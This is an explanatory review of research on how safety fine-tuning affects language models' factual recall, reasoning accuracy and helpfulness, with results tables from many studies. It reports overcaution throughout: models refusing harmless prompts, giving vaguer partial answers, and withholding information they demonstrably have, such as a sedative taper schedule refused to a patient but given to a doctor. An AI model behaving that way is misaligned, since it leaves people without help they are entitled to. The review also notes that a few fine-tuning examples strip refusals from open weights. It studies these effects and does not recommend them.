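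Each old fact's representation also drifts separately, towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. This drift is slow at first but accumulates, and it causes the lasting loss. Removing the common shift cannot reverse it, because the drift differs from fact to fact.

The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B when the researchers taught it facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. With four times as many people, the collapse was deeper and lasted longer. But when they taught it the manufacturers of real products, recall of the old facts never recovered on its own and kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. The researchers think this is because the maker can be partly predicted from the product, as a carmaker can from a car model, so the common direction stays useful and training doesn't remove it.

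Even then, most of the old facts were still stored, since the model could recall them again once the strongest direction was removed from each weight update. A long, steady decline can therefore look like erasure when much of the knowledge is still stored but harder to recall. The explanation for why facts about people and facts about products differed is less certain, because the two sets differ in other ways and the experiments used only one pretrained model.

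### Could refusal training cause the same shift?

Palit and colleagues did not test refusal training, so applying their mechanism to it is an inference. The conditions look similar, though. Transformers have normalization, requests to a chat model share a template and much of their phrasing, and nearly all refusals begin with the same few words. Training on harmful requests alone could therefore move the representations of all requests, including trivia questions, towards those words. The model would then refuse trivia questions or answer them less well, even though it still stored the facts.

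If the analogy holds, more refusal training would not undo the shift. The features that harmful requests share predict the reply almost completely, much as a product can suggest its maker, so the model doesn't have to learn a separate response to each request. Adding harmless requests with ordinary answers should weaken the shift, because the errors would no longer all point in the same direction. Researchers could test this by removing the strongest direction from the weight changes after refusal training and counting how many trivia questions the model can answer again.

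### Knowledge scores after safety fine-tuning

Measured losses after actual safety fine-tuning range from negligible to large. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to refuse dangerous requests with psychological support, such as a calming exercise and a helpline number. They trained it on 7,019 refusals based on 14 handwritten replies, using LoRA with a rank of 1, the smallest possible. The model's MMLU score fell from 84.4 to 80.2 percent. Its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, barely changed, from 63.8 to 64.1 percent.

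The MMLU drop is far larger than the margin of error, and false refusals are an unlikely cause. On XSTest, the trained model refused 3.6 percent of harmless prompts, down from 13.2 percent. The researchers also used an evaluation package whose standard version of MMLU takes the most probable of the four options as the answer. A model cannot lose points by refusing in that version, so the training must have changed how it ranked the options. Llama lost a similar amount, 5.5 points, in Guo and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 refusal examples.

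A changed ranking still does not prove that the model has lost the facts. Barmina and colleagues also gave the original model their guidance as a prompt, without any training. Compared with a one-line prompt, the guidance left the MMLU score about the same (84.5 and 85.1 percent) but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test with fixed options, from 62.1 to 57.1 percent. A prompt cannot erase knowledge, so this drop came from interference. The 4 points lost on MMLU after training could have the same cause, and only a recovery test would show how much of that loss is permanent.

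Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted refusals separately from wrong answers in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They fine-tuned three chat models to refuse harmful requests (safety refusals) and questions the model cannot answer reliably (knowledge refusals). The safety data was also meant to prevent needless refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the results, in percent, on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU.

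| Model and training | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, safety only | 48.5 | 19.2 | 32.3 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, knowledge then safety | 57.5 | 12.0 | 30.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, safety then knowledge | 42.2 | 8.3 | 49.5 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.3 | 30.3 | 24.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety only | 39.5 | 20.6 | 40.0 | 67.5 |
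| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge then safety | 44.8 | 11.6 | 43.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety then knowledge | 41.1 | 15.3 | 43.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 68.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, safety only | 45.5 | 12.6 | 41.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, knowledge then safety | 67.5 | 8.8 | 23.7 | 69.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, safety then knowledge | 43.6 | 11.5 | 44.9 | 60.3 |

Safety training alone lowered Llama's TriviaQA score by 14.6 points. If the refused questions were of average difficulty, 11.5 of those points were lost because the model stopped answering some questions, and 3.1 because it was less accurate on the rest. On the same assumption, refusals account for the entire loss in Qwen and Gemma, because their accuracy rose on the questions they still answered.

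Caution about harm is a poor explanation for the new refusals, because trivia questions seldom look dangerous. After the same training, Llama and Qwen refused fewer of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in XSTest, with Llama's rate falling from 26.4 to 12.4 percent. Both models seem to have become more likely to respond with "I don't know". Those responses could be overly cautious, or they could accurately reflect that the facts had become harder to retrieve.

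Training the models in two steps gives better evidence that they kept their factual knowledge. Training Gemma on knowledge refusals alone lowered its share of correct answers from 68.2 to 53.3 percent, and safety training then raised it to 67.5 percent. Safety examples are unlikely to have taught Gemma so many trivia answers, so it must have known most of them and withheld them. In Llama, safety training after knowledge refusals raised the share from 51.6 to 57.5 percent.

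The reverse order did much more damage. Llama then refused about half of the trivia questions and 74.8 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and lost 16 points on MMLU. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training followed by knowledge-refusal training suppresses answers in general. The drops in MMLU are harder to interpret because the scores do not separate refusals from wrong answers.

One reason the two kinds of training interfere is that the models represent refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety in similar ways. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of a fictional person, which the model cannot know, a request for the number of a real private person, which it should not give out, and a harmless, answerable version of each. They computed one refusal direction from the knowledge pairs and another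 from the safety pairs. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model.

A probe trained on safety refusals also classified 80 to 86 percent of the knowledge cases correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 percent of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. The two kinds of refusal differed clearly only in the last layers, where one favoured words about availability and the other favoured words about law and privacy. Safety training that strengthens what they share could therefore also produce more "I don't know" replies. The researchers kept only sets in which every model refused and answered as intended, so the overlap may be smaller for ambiguous requests.

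### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping the model's general coding skills. The company planned to publish the model's weights.

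*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent.

The fall in ability here was intentional. A comparison of two versions that differ in their data shows that removing the data lowered the model's success on the test by only about a tenth. A model that understands software well can work out many attacks without having seen examples. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it may have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

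If material was withheld from a model's training data, anyone who downloads the weights can still teach it to the model, but they have to supply the material. They don't need to supply it if the model already knows the answer and was only trained to refuse. The ten examples that removed Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals taught it nothing about the harmful subjects.

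## What happens to reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, often using thousands of tokens to try out approaches and check its work. Developers train an ordinary chat model to do this. The training tends to weaken refusals, so they often follow it with safety fine-tuning. The safety tax is the fall in reasoning accuracy after this fine-tuning. A reasoning model can lose accuracy in all the ways described so far. Unlike other models, it can also lose accuracy because it stops reasoning at length, even though it still can.

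### The safety tax in one model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had fine-tuned from the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. They fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies, for five passes through the data (epochs), with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. In one of their two datasets, DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!" In the other, SafeChain, a larger reasoning model wrote a long chain of thought for each request.

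The table shows the 2025 results in percent. AIME24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MATH500 has 500 mostly easier mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
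| After short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

AIME24 makes up a third of the average, but the number of correct answers on it fell only from 12 to 4 or 9. The losses on the larger benchmarks are stronger evidence.

After training on short refusals, the reasoning model scored lower than the chat model it was built from, so losing all the gains from reasoning training would not fully explain the drop. One possible explanation is that the chat model at least works through a problem in its answer, while the safety-trained model had learned to keep both its thinking and its answer short.

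Another possible explanation is that the model refused some of the problems. Neither training set contained harmless requests, and Xue and colleagues found that refusal training can make a model refuse school mathematics. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the short-refusal training on the smaller s1.1-7B. The trained model's replies to MATH500 problems shared few words with the original's, which the researchers attribute to stock safety phrases it picked up in training, such as the fixed thought. The trained model also refused about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the original refused none. Part of the safety tax may therefore be ordinary false refusal.

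### A habit of brief thinking

Huang and colleagues give the models' replies to one question, which asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The original model thought for more than 700 words, the version trained on refusals with reasoning for a few hundred, and the version trained on short refusals for one sentence. This fits the idea that safety training teaches a model to think briefly, but replies to a single offensive question are little evidence of how long a model thinks about mathematics.

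Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea more directly. They trained four models on 1,000 safe replies to harmful requests and 100 harmless prompts with answers. They varied the thinking before the refusals, making it long, short, a checklist of eight kinds of harm, or empty. The table gives average accuracy on MATH500, AIME24 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

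| Model | Before | Long | Short | Checklist | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 54.4 |

Training on short thoughts reduced accuracy no more than training on long ones, so brief thoughts about harmful requests do not by themselves ruin a model's ability to do math. Training on empty thoughts greatly reduced accuracy in the two largest models. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy, but attacks on it succeeded as often as before (63.3 percent of the time), so it may have learned very little from the empty thoughts.

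The losses in the two largest models look more like skipped thinking than lost ability. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9 to 25.9 percent on programming but did not change on AIME24. The 32-billion-parameter model improved slightly on programming but fell from 92.2 to 52.2 percent on MATH500. It still solved 52.5 percent of the AIME24 problems, which are much harder. The original 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly fewer AIME24 problems, 49.2 percent, but 93.0 percent of MATH500. A model that can solve half of AIME24 should find most of MATH500 easy, so the 32-billion-parameter model probably answered many of the easier problems without thinking. It refused only 3.3 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so refusals are an unlikely cause.

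Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *ThinkSafe*. They deleted the reasoning from the refusals in their training data but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts. R1-Distill-8B then averaged 64.1 percent on four reasoning benchmarks, compared with 67.57 percent when the refusals included reasoning. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may destabilise a model's chain of thought, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

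Safety training may also change how a model thinks without making it think less. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, measured how undecided a model was about its next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where it often reconsiders its approach. Their measure was the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. They made every version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B follow the original model's reasoning on AIME24, so differences in length could not affect the result. Average entropy fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after supervised safety training, but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Jia and colleagues argue that supervised training makes the model explore too little. Its AIME24 score did not suffer, however: it was 46.30 percent before supervised training and 46.88 percent after.

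### Training text unlike the model's own

Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of each token in the example reply in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The model therefore changes little when trained on text it might have written itself, but unfamiliar phrasing changes it at almost every word, including words unrelated to safety.

Huang and colleagues suspected this cause when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Training on reasoned refusals written by a related DeepSeek model lowered its GPQA score only from 55.56 to 54.55 percent, or by two questions, while training on short refusals lowered it by 15 points. But the reasoned refusals reduced harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent, so the model may have changed little overall. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA after the same training and became no safer.

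Xie and colleagues tested the explanation by having the model rewrite its own safety data, a method they call distribution-grounded refinement:

1. They take an existing safety dataset, in which each request comes with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. They show the model the chain of thought and ask it to express the reasoning in its own words. They do the same separately for the answer.
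3. They reject a rewrite if it runs past 5,000 tokens or contains phrases in which the model comments on the rewriting task. In those cases they keep the original text.
4. They fine-tune the model on the result in the usual way.

They applied this to s1.1-7B with full fine-tuning. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe replies to 38.3 percent of harmful prompts.

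| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe replies, original text | Safe replies, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

In s1.1-32B, short refusals lowered the reasoning average from 68.4 to 47.0 percent, and rewritten ones to 60.1 percent.

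Rewriting clearly helps, but why it helps is less certain. It helped least with STAR-1 and most with the two datasets whose reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Rewriting replaces one repeated thought with many different ones and may also make the reasoning longer. Repetition itself could do harm, because identical replies push the model in the same direction on every example, much like the common shift that Palit and colleagues described for facts.

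Xie and colleagues also report that reasoning accuracy correlated with how similar the trained model's answers to mathematics problems were to the original model's. This is weak evidence of cause, since a model that stops solving problems will also write different answers. Their evaluation also limited thinking and answer to a combined 5,000 tokens. Under that limit, the original s1.1-7B scored 28.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4 percent. The scores therefore probably reflect how quickly a model finishes as well as what it can solve.

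Lee and colleagues go further and have the model write its safety data from scratch. They put an instruction to refuse before each harmful request, keep the replies that a safety classifier accepts, and train the model to give those replies without the instruction. To justify this, they prove that

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

KL measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here p is the model's original distribution over replies to a request, α is the probability that one of its replies passes the classifier, p⁺ is the same distribution restricted to replies that pass, and r is any distribution over passing replies. The first term on the right is unavoidable. The second is zero only if r equals p⁺, so the smallest possible change is to p⁺, the distribution of the model's own safe replies. The instruction to refuse distorts these replies somewhat, and accuracy may fall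 even if the change in distribution is small.

In one experiment, the source of the safety training data made a large difference. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 64.87 percent on reasoning before safety training and 64.39 percent after training on data it had generated itself. Training instead on data from R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size, lowered its score by 22.6 points, to about 42 percent. R1-Distill-1.5B itself scored 53.8 percent, so copying a weaker reasoner doesn't fully explain the drop.

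Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found a much smaller benefit from training on the model's own replies. They fully fine-tuned five models, using prompts from a single dataset. Average reasoning accuracy was 68.3 percent before safety training, 63.8 percent after training on another model's replies, and 64.8 percent after training on the model's own. Using the model's own replies therefore recovered only about 1 of the 4.5 points lost.

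Fu and colleagues recovered another 3 points by changing how the model learns. During training, the model writes a new reply instead of copying a finished one. A frozen copy of the original model is given the same reply, plus a hidden instruction to refuse if the request is harmful or to help if it is harmless. Training moves the model's probabilities at every token towards the frozen copy's, so almost nothing changes where the two already agree. In Qwen3-0.6B, the gap between the two sets of probabilities on harmful requests was largest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30.

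This method left average accuracy at 67.9 percent, within half a point of the original, although Qwen3-0.6B lost almost 4 points. *EOPSA* (2026) finds that about 80 percent of the training signal in such methods falls on about 8 percent of the tokens. Much of the rest reflects differences in style, and training on those can damage general abilities, so *EOPSA* trains only on the tokens that matter for safety.

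### Updates that disturb reasoning

If safety training harms reasoning by disturbing weights that reasoning depends on, larger updates should do more harm. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning rates on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and found the best balance between safety and reasoning at 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate Huang and colleagues used. Higher rates markedly reduced reasoning accuracy and also made the model less safe.

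Results with the STAR-1 dataset also suggest that a lower learning rate helps preserve reasoning. Jia and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on it for five epochs at the lower rate, and average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks stayed at 54.5 percent. Qwen3-8B went from 67.7 to 68.1 percent. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1, also for five epochs but at ten times the rate, and it lost 17 points. The models and benchmarks differed, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. Training with LoRA, which restricts the updates in another way, also tends to reduce the loss in reasoning accuracy.

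Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the safety tax a formal definition:

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)),

where J is the model's expected score on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights after. The tax is zero if reasoning improves or stays level. They use the same first-order argument as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*: a small safety update costs accuracy when the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r conflict, that is, when g_s · g_r is negative.

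Their remedy is to remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r.

Suppose the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s is (−2, 3). Their dot product is −2, so the safety update would harm reasoning. The correction changes g_s to (0, 3), which keeps only the part that does not affect reasoning. If the gradients do not conflict, the correction leaves g_s unchanged.

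This removes the tax only to first order. Sun and colleagues show that the remaining loss is at most

(L/2) Σ η² ‖d‖²,

where d is the combined update at each step and L limits how quickly the reasoning gradient can change. Because the learning rate enters as a square, one step at a tenth of the rate contributes a hundredth as much to this limit. The calculation also relies on the reasoning problems in the training mix, so it offers less protection for abilities that those problems do not exercise.

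The full method uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program or another model can check. For mathematics, the reward depends on the final answer, and for code, it depends on whether the program works. For harmful requests, GPT-4o grades four things: whether the model's reasoning assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. The training mix also includes harmless requests that look dangerous.

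Average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge changed little. They rose from 45.9 to 47.4 percent in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 percent in a 14-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 percent. Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6 to 85.3 percent.

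Their claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is slightly too strong. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. The average rate of false refusals on three tests also rose from about 5 percent to 22 percent, a side effect that reasoning benchmarks do not measure.

Correcting the gradients produced only part of the result. Without the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 lower on LiveCodeBench. Without reasoning problems in the training mix, it scored 2.5 and 3.6 points lower. Gradient interference is therefore a cause of the drop in reasoning scores, but it could either damage the model's ability to reason or make the model less likely to use it.

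### Separating a habit from a lost ability

None of these experiments compares how long a model thinks about benchmark problems before and after safety training, or tests whether lost performance can be recovered. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model has forgotten how to solve a problem or learned to answer too soon, because it gets the problem wrong in either case.

An experiment could test whether safety training damages a model's reasoning ability or only shortens its thinking. Researchers would give the same problems to the model before and after safety training, with a generous token limit. They would first count refusals and empty thoughts, and record the length of thinking on every other problem. They would then make the safety-trained model think for as long as the original did, by blocking the token that ends its chain of thought. If accuracy returned, the ability was intact.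 They would also cut the original model's thinking to the safety-trained model's length. If its accuracy fell to the safety-trained model's level, shorter thinking would be enough to explain the drop in accuracy after safety training.

If longer thinking did not help, the model might be using the extra length to repeat itself. Researchers could give it the first few sentences of the original model's reasoning, stopping before any step that gives away the solution. If it then solved the problem, it would still have most of the skill and only have trouble starting its reasoning well.

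The last step would be a recovery test. Researchers would briefly retrain the safety-trained model on long chains of thought about subjects other than mathematics, then test it on mathematics. They should retrain Qwen-32B-instruct the same way as a control, since about 1,000 worked solutions were enough to turn it into s1.1-32B. If the safety-trained model recovered much faster than Qwen-32B-instruct improved, it must have kept some of what reasoning training had taught it. If both improved at the same rate, the retraining would probably be teaching the skill again.

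## Answers that are given but less useful

A model can also become less useful by leaving out detail it used to give, even when it doesn't refuse or make a mistake. Most benchmarks for false refusals miss this because they sort replies only into refusals and answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) adds a category called partial compliance, for replies that seem cooperative but are vague or incomplete.

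Counting partial refusals separately can change how well a training method appears to work. *UpSafe°C* (2025) tested a new safety method on the hardest prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. The original model refused 26 percent of them outright, compared with 40 percent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 30 percent after the new method. The new method therefore avoided most of the added outright refusals. But full answers fell from 72 percent to 60 percent, almost as low as the 59 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, because nearly 10 percent of the new version's replies were partial refusals. These had a median length of 2,227 characters, compared with 2,787 for full answers, so length alone would not reliably identify them. Some may still help the user, since a partial refusal can address a harmless reading of the prompt.

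### Measuring Safety Cost

Yoon and colleagues had a judge compare two answers to the same harmless prompt. For each language L, they define

Cost_L = P(reference model preferred over safety-trained model | L),

where the reference is the same model without its refusal mechanism. They tested large models from four families: Llama-3.3, Qwen2.5, Gemma-3 and Qwen3. They took 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and had GPT-4o translate them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, in both orders.

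The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge found the safety-trained model less helpful than the other model, averaged over the three sets of prompts. A tie counts as half, so 50 percent means that the two models are equally helpful, and a lower figure means that the judge found the safety-trained model more helpful overall. The last two columns give the difference from English in percentage points, first for all pairs and then only for pairs of similar length.

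| Model | English | Other five languages | Difference | Difference at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces usefulness more in other languages than in English. Their results support this for Qwen2.5 and Gemma, but Llama shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. They attribute Qwen3's smaller loss outside English to safety training taking effect less often there. The evidence for this is modest, since the safety-trained Qwen3's rate of unsafe replies to harmful prompts was 72 percentage points below its reference's in English and 65 to 72 points below in the other languages.

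In English, the averages for Qwen2.5 and Gemma are below 50, meaning the judge clearly preferred the safety-trained versions to their references. The figures therefore do not show that safety training made those models less helpful overall. They are better evidence of where any loss of helpfulness is larger or smaller.

### Costs with and without refusals

Yoon and colleagues also counted how often each model refused, to see how much of the cost came from refusals. The table shows the results for Gemma. "Extra refusals" is the safety-trained model's refusal rate minus the reference's, in percentage points, and the cost is in percent.

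| Language | OR-Bench-Hard: extra refusals | OR-Bench-Hard: cost | OR-Bench: extra refusals | OR-Bench: cost | XSTest: extra refusals | XSTest: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22 | 24.0 | 1 | 7.5 | 14 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 37 | 42.5 | 5 | 25.0 | 9 | 33.3 |
| Vietnamese | 53 | 54.0 | 8 | 25.7 | 20 | 33.0 |
| Arabic | 46 | 53.0 | 8 | 24.3 | 14 | 33.3 |
| Korean | 33 | 41.5 | 6 | 33.0 | 11 | 38.2 |
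| Thai | 41 | 49.0 | 7 | 28.2 | 21 | 38.5 |

On OR-Bench-Hard, ranking the six languages by Gemma's refusals gives the same order as ranking them by its loss in usefulness. When one model refuses and the other answers, the judge nearly always prefers the answer, so refusals probably account for most of Gemma's loss on these prompts. Refusals match the loss much less closely in Llama, which refused 7 points more often in English and 9 points more often in Chinese, but whose loss was 57.8 percent in English and 42.5 percent in Chinese.

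Refusals explain much less of the loss of usefulness on the other two sets. On OR-Bench, Gemma's extra refusals were 5 points higher in Korean than in English, but its loss of usefulness was 25.5 points higher. One more refusal in 100 prompts can raise the loss by at most 1 point, so at least 20 points must come from differences between the answers. On XSTest, Gemma had fewer extra refusals in Korean than in English, but its loss was 17 points higher. In the other three models, extra refusals on these two sets ranged from −1 to 9 points.

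These results show that answers can differ in helpfulness even when refusal rates barely differ, but they are weaker evidence that safety training made answers less helpful. Yoon and colleagues compare the difference in refusal rates, which is zero when the models refuse equally often, with a cost that is 50 percent when the models are equally helpful. So a cost of 25 percent with few extra refusals does not mean that a quarter of the usefulness was lost. In Llama's Korean answers on OR-Bench, both models refused 1 percent of prompts and the cost was 56.2 percent. That suggests a loss, but with only 100 prompts, the 6-point difference from 50 could be chance.

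The researchers had GPT-4.1 label the judge's reasons for preferring one answer over the other in pairs where both models answered. The most common reasons concerned informativeness, meaning how many usable steps or examples an answer gave and how much of the subject it covered. Correctness and clear organisation came next. The judge's instructions were to prefer the answer that withheld less and to consider only informativeness and usefulness, which probably contributed to this result. As described, the labelling also includes pairs that the safety-trained model won, so the labels don't show which model gave the better answers.

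In one pair, the user asked how to test security cameras. The safety-trained Qwen2.5 gave ten correct steps, and the reference gave fourteen, adding checks on camera movement and the connection to the alarm. The judge slightly preferred the longer list. None of the added steps was dangerous, so caution about harm does not obviously explain why the safety-trained model left them out.

### Checks on the judge and the reference model

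Yoon and colleagues checked the AI judge against one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, who each compared about 100 pairs of answers. The speakers agreed with the judge on 77 to 78 percent of pairs, counting ties (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 to 0.66). When both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88 to 93 percent of the time. With only one speaker per language, the study could not measure how often two people would agree. A second AI judge, GPT-5.2, found similar gaps between English and the other languages it was tested on. Translating the answers back into English before judging hardly changed the average loss in usefulness.

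The reference model is a bigger problem, because removing the refusal mechanism somewhat damaged other abilities. On a set of multilingual tests, it lowered Gemma's average score from 66.0 to 62.2 and Qwen3's from 69.2 to 65.5, but Llama's by only 0.4 points. Comparing a safety-tuned model with a damaged reference hides some of the loss in usefulness caused by safety fine-tuning.

Damage that varied by language could also create a false gap. Test scores dropped by similar amounts across languages, but relative answer length varied. In English, the Gemma reference's answers were typically 0.71 times as long as the safety-trained model's, while in the other languages the ratio was between 0.94 and 1.07. Gemma's small loss of usefulness in English may therefore partly reflect a reference that became too brief in that language. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, 69 percent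 of Gemma's gap and 73 percent of Qwen2.5's remained. This check may be too strict, because it discards pairs in which safety training made the answer much shorter.

They also repeated the comparison on 300 instructions that do not look sensitive. The gap between English and the other languages fell from 10.9 points to −0.1 in Qwen2.5, and from 19.3 to 6.2 in Gemma. Most of the gap therefore depends on sensitive-looking prompts, as one would expect if safety training caused it, although about a third of Gemma's gap remains without them.

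The replication compares two specially trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, one with safety data and one without, so it does not rely on the edited reference. Its English result is direct evidence that safety data can make a model less helpful on harmless prompts. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, however, the judge preferred the version without safety data only 41.6 percent of the time on average, so the version with safety data was more helpful. (Korean is missing because the small models wrote broken Korean.) The experiment reproduces the smaller loss of helpfulness outside English seen in the larger Qwen3, but it cannot confirm the greater loss in Gemma and Qwen2.5. The published measurements of this loss also do not separate refusals from less substantial answers.

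### Missing knowledge or a habit of saying less

A thinner answer can come from lost knowledge or from a learned reluctance to give detail. Developers sometimes train that reluctance on purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. When a full answer might help someone do harm, the model learns to give general guidance without the operational details. The reward for each reply is

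r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little. The best reply to a borderline request is therefore often one that leaves something out.

The researchers compared this method with refusal training in two models that otherwise had the same training. On prompts about illegal activities, some of them harmless, human reviewers found the new model more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30 percent of the time. The rest were ties. The reviewers rated 90 percent of the new model's replies as safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. Partial answers can therefore be better than refusals, but the comparison cannot show how much detail either method removed because it did not include a model without safety training.

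Asking for the same information in another way can show whether a model has it. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 22 pairs of medical prompts, in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same case. In one case, a patient with ten days of sedatives left could not see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asked how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus warned the patient about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription, but none of its five replies gave a schedule for reducing the dose. All five of its replies to the doctor did, so the model could produce a schedule and withheld it from the patient.

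Across five models, replies to patients left out more. On a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omission, the average gap was 0.38 when Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies and 0.22 when Gemini 3 Flash did. Models also performed 13.1 percentage points worse for patients on actions likely to conflict with safety training, such as giving the schedule, but not significantly worse on other actions. That pattern fits learned reluctance better than missing knowledge. But the two versions of each case also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, and Gringras did not compare models before and after safety training. Llama 4 did badly on both versions, so its omissions may reflect ignorance.

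In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models about social values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa and compared the results with human surveys. During general post-training, the refusal rate of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 on sensitive questions rose from 9 to 36 percent, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate. When models refused, the researchers read the probabilities the models assigned to the listed answers. These matched the surveys slightly better than the answers the models gave freely to other sensitive questions (0.718 compared with 0.690 on a scale from 0 to 1). Part of that small difference could come from the questions, since the refused questions were not the same as the answered ones.

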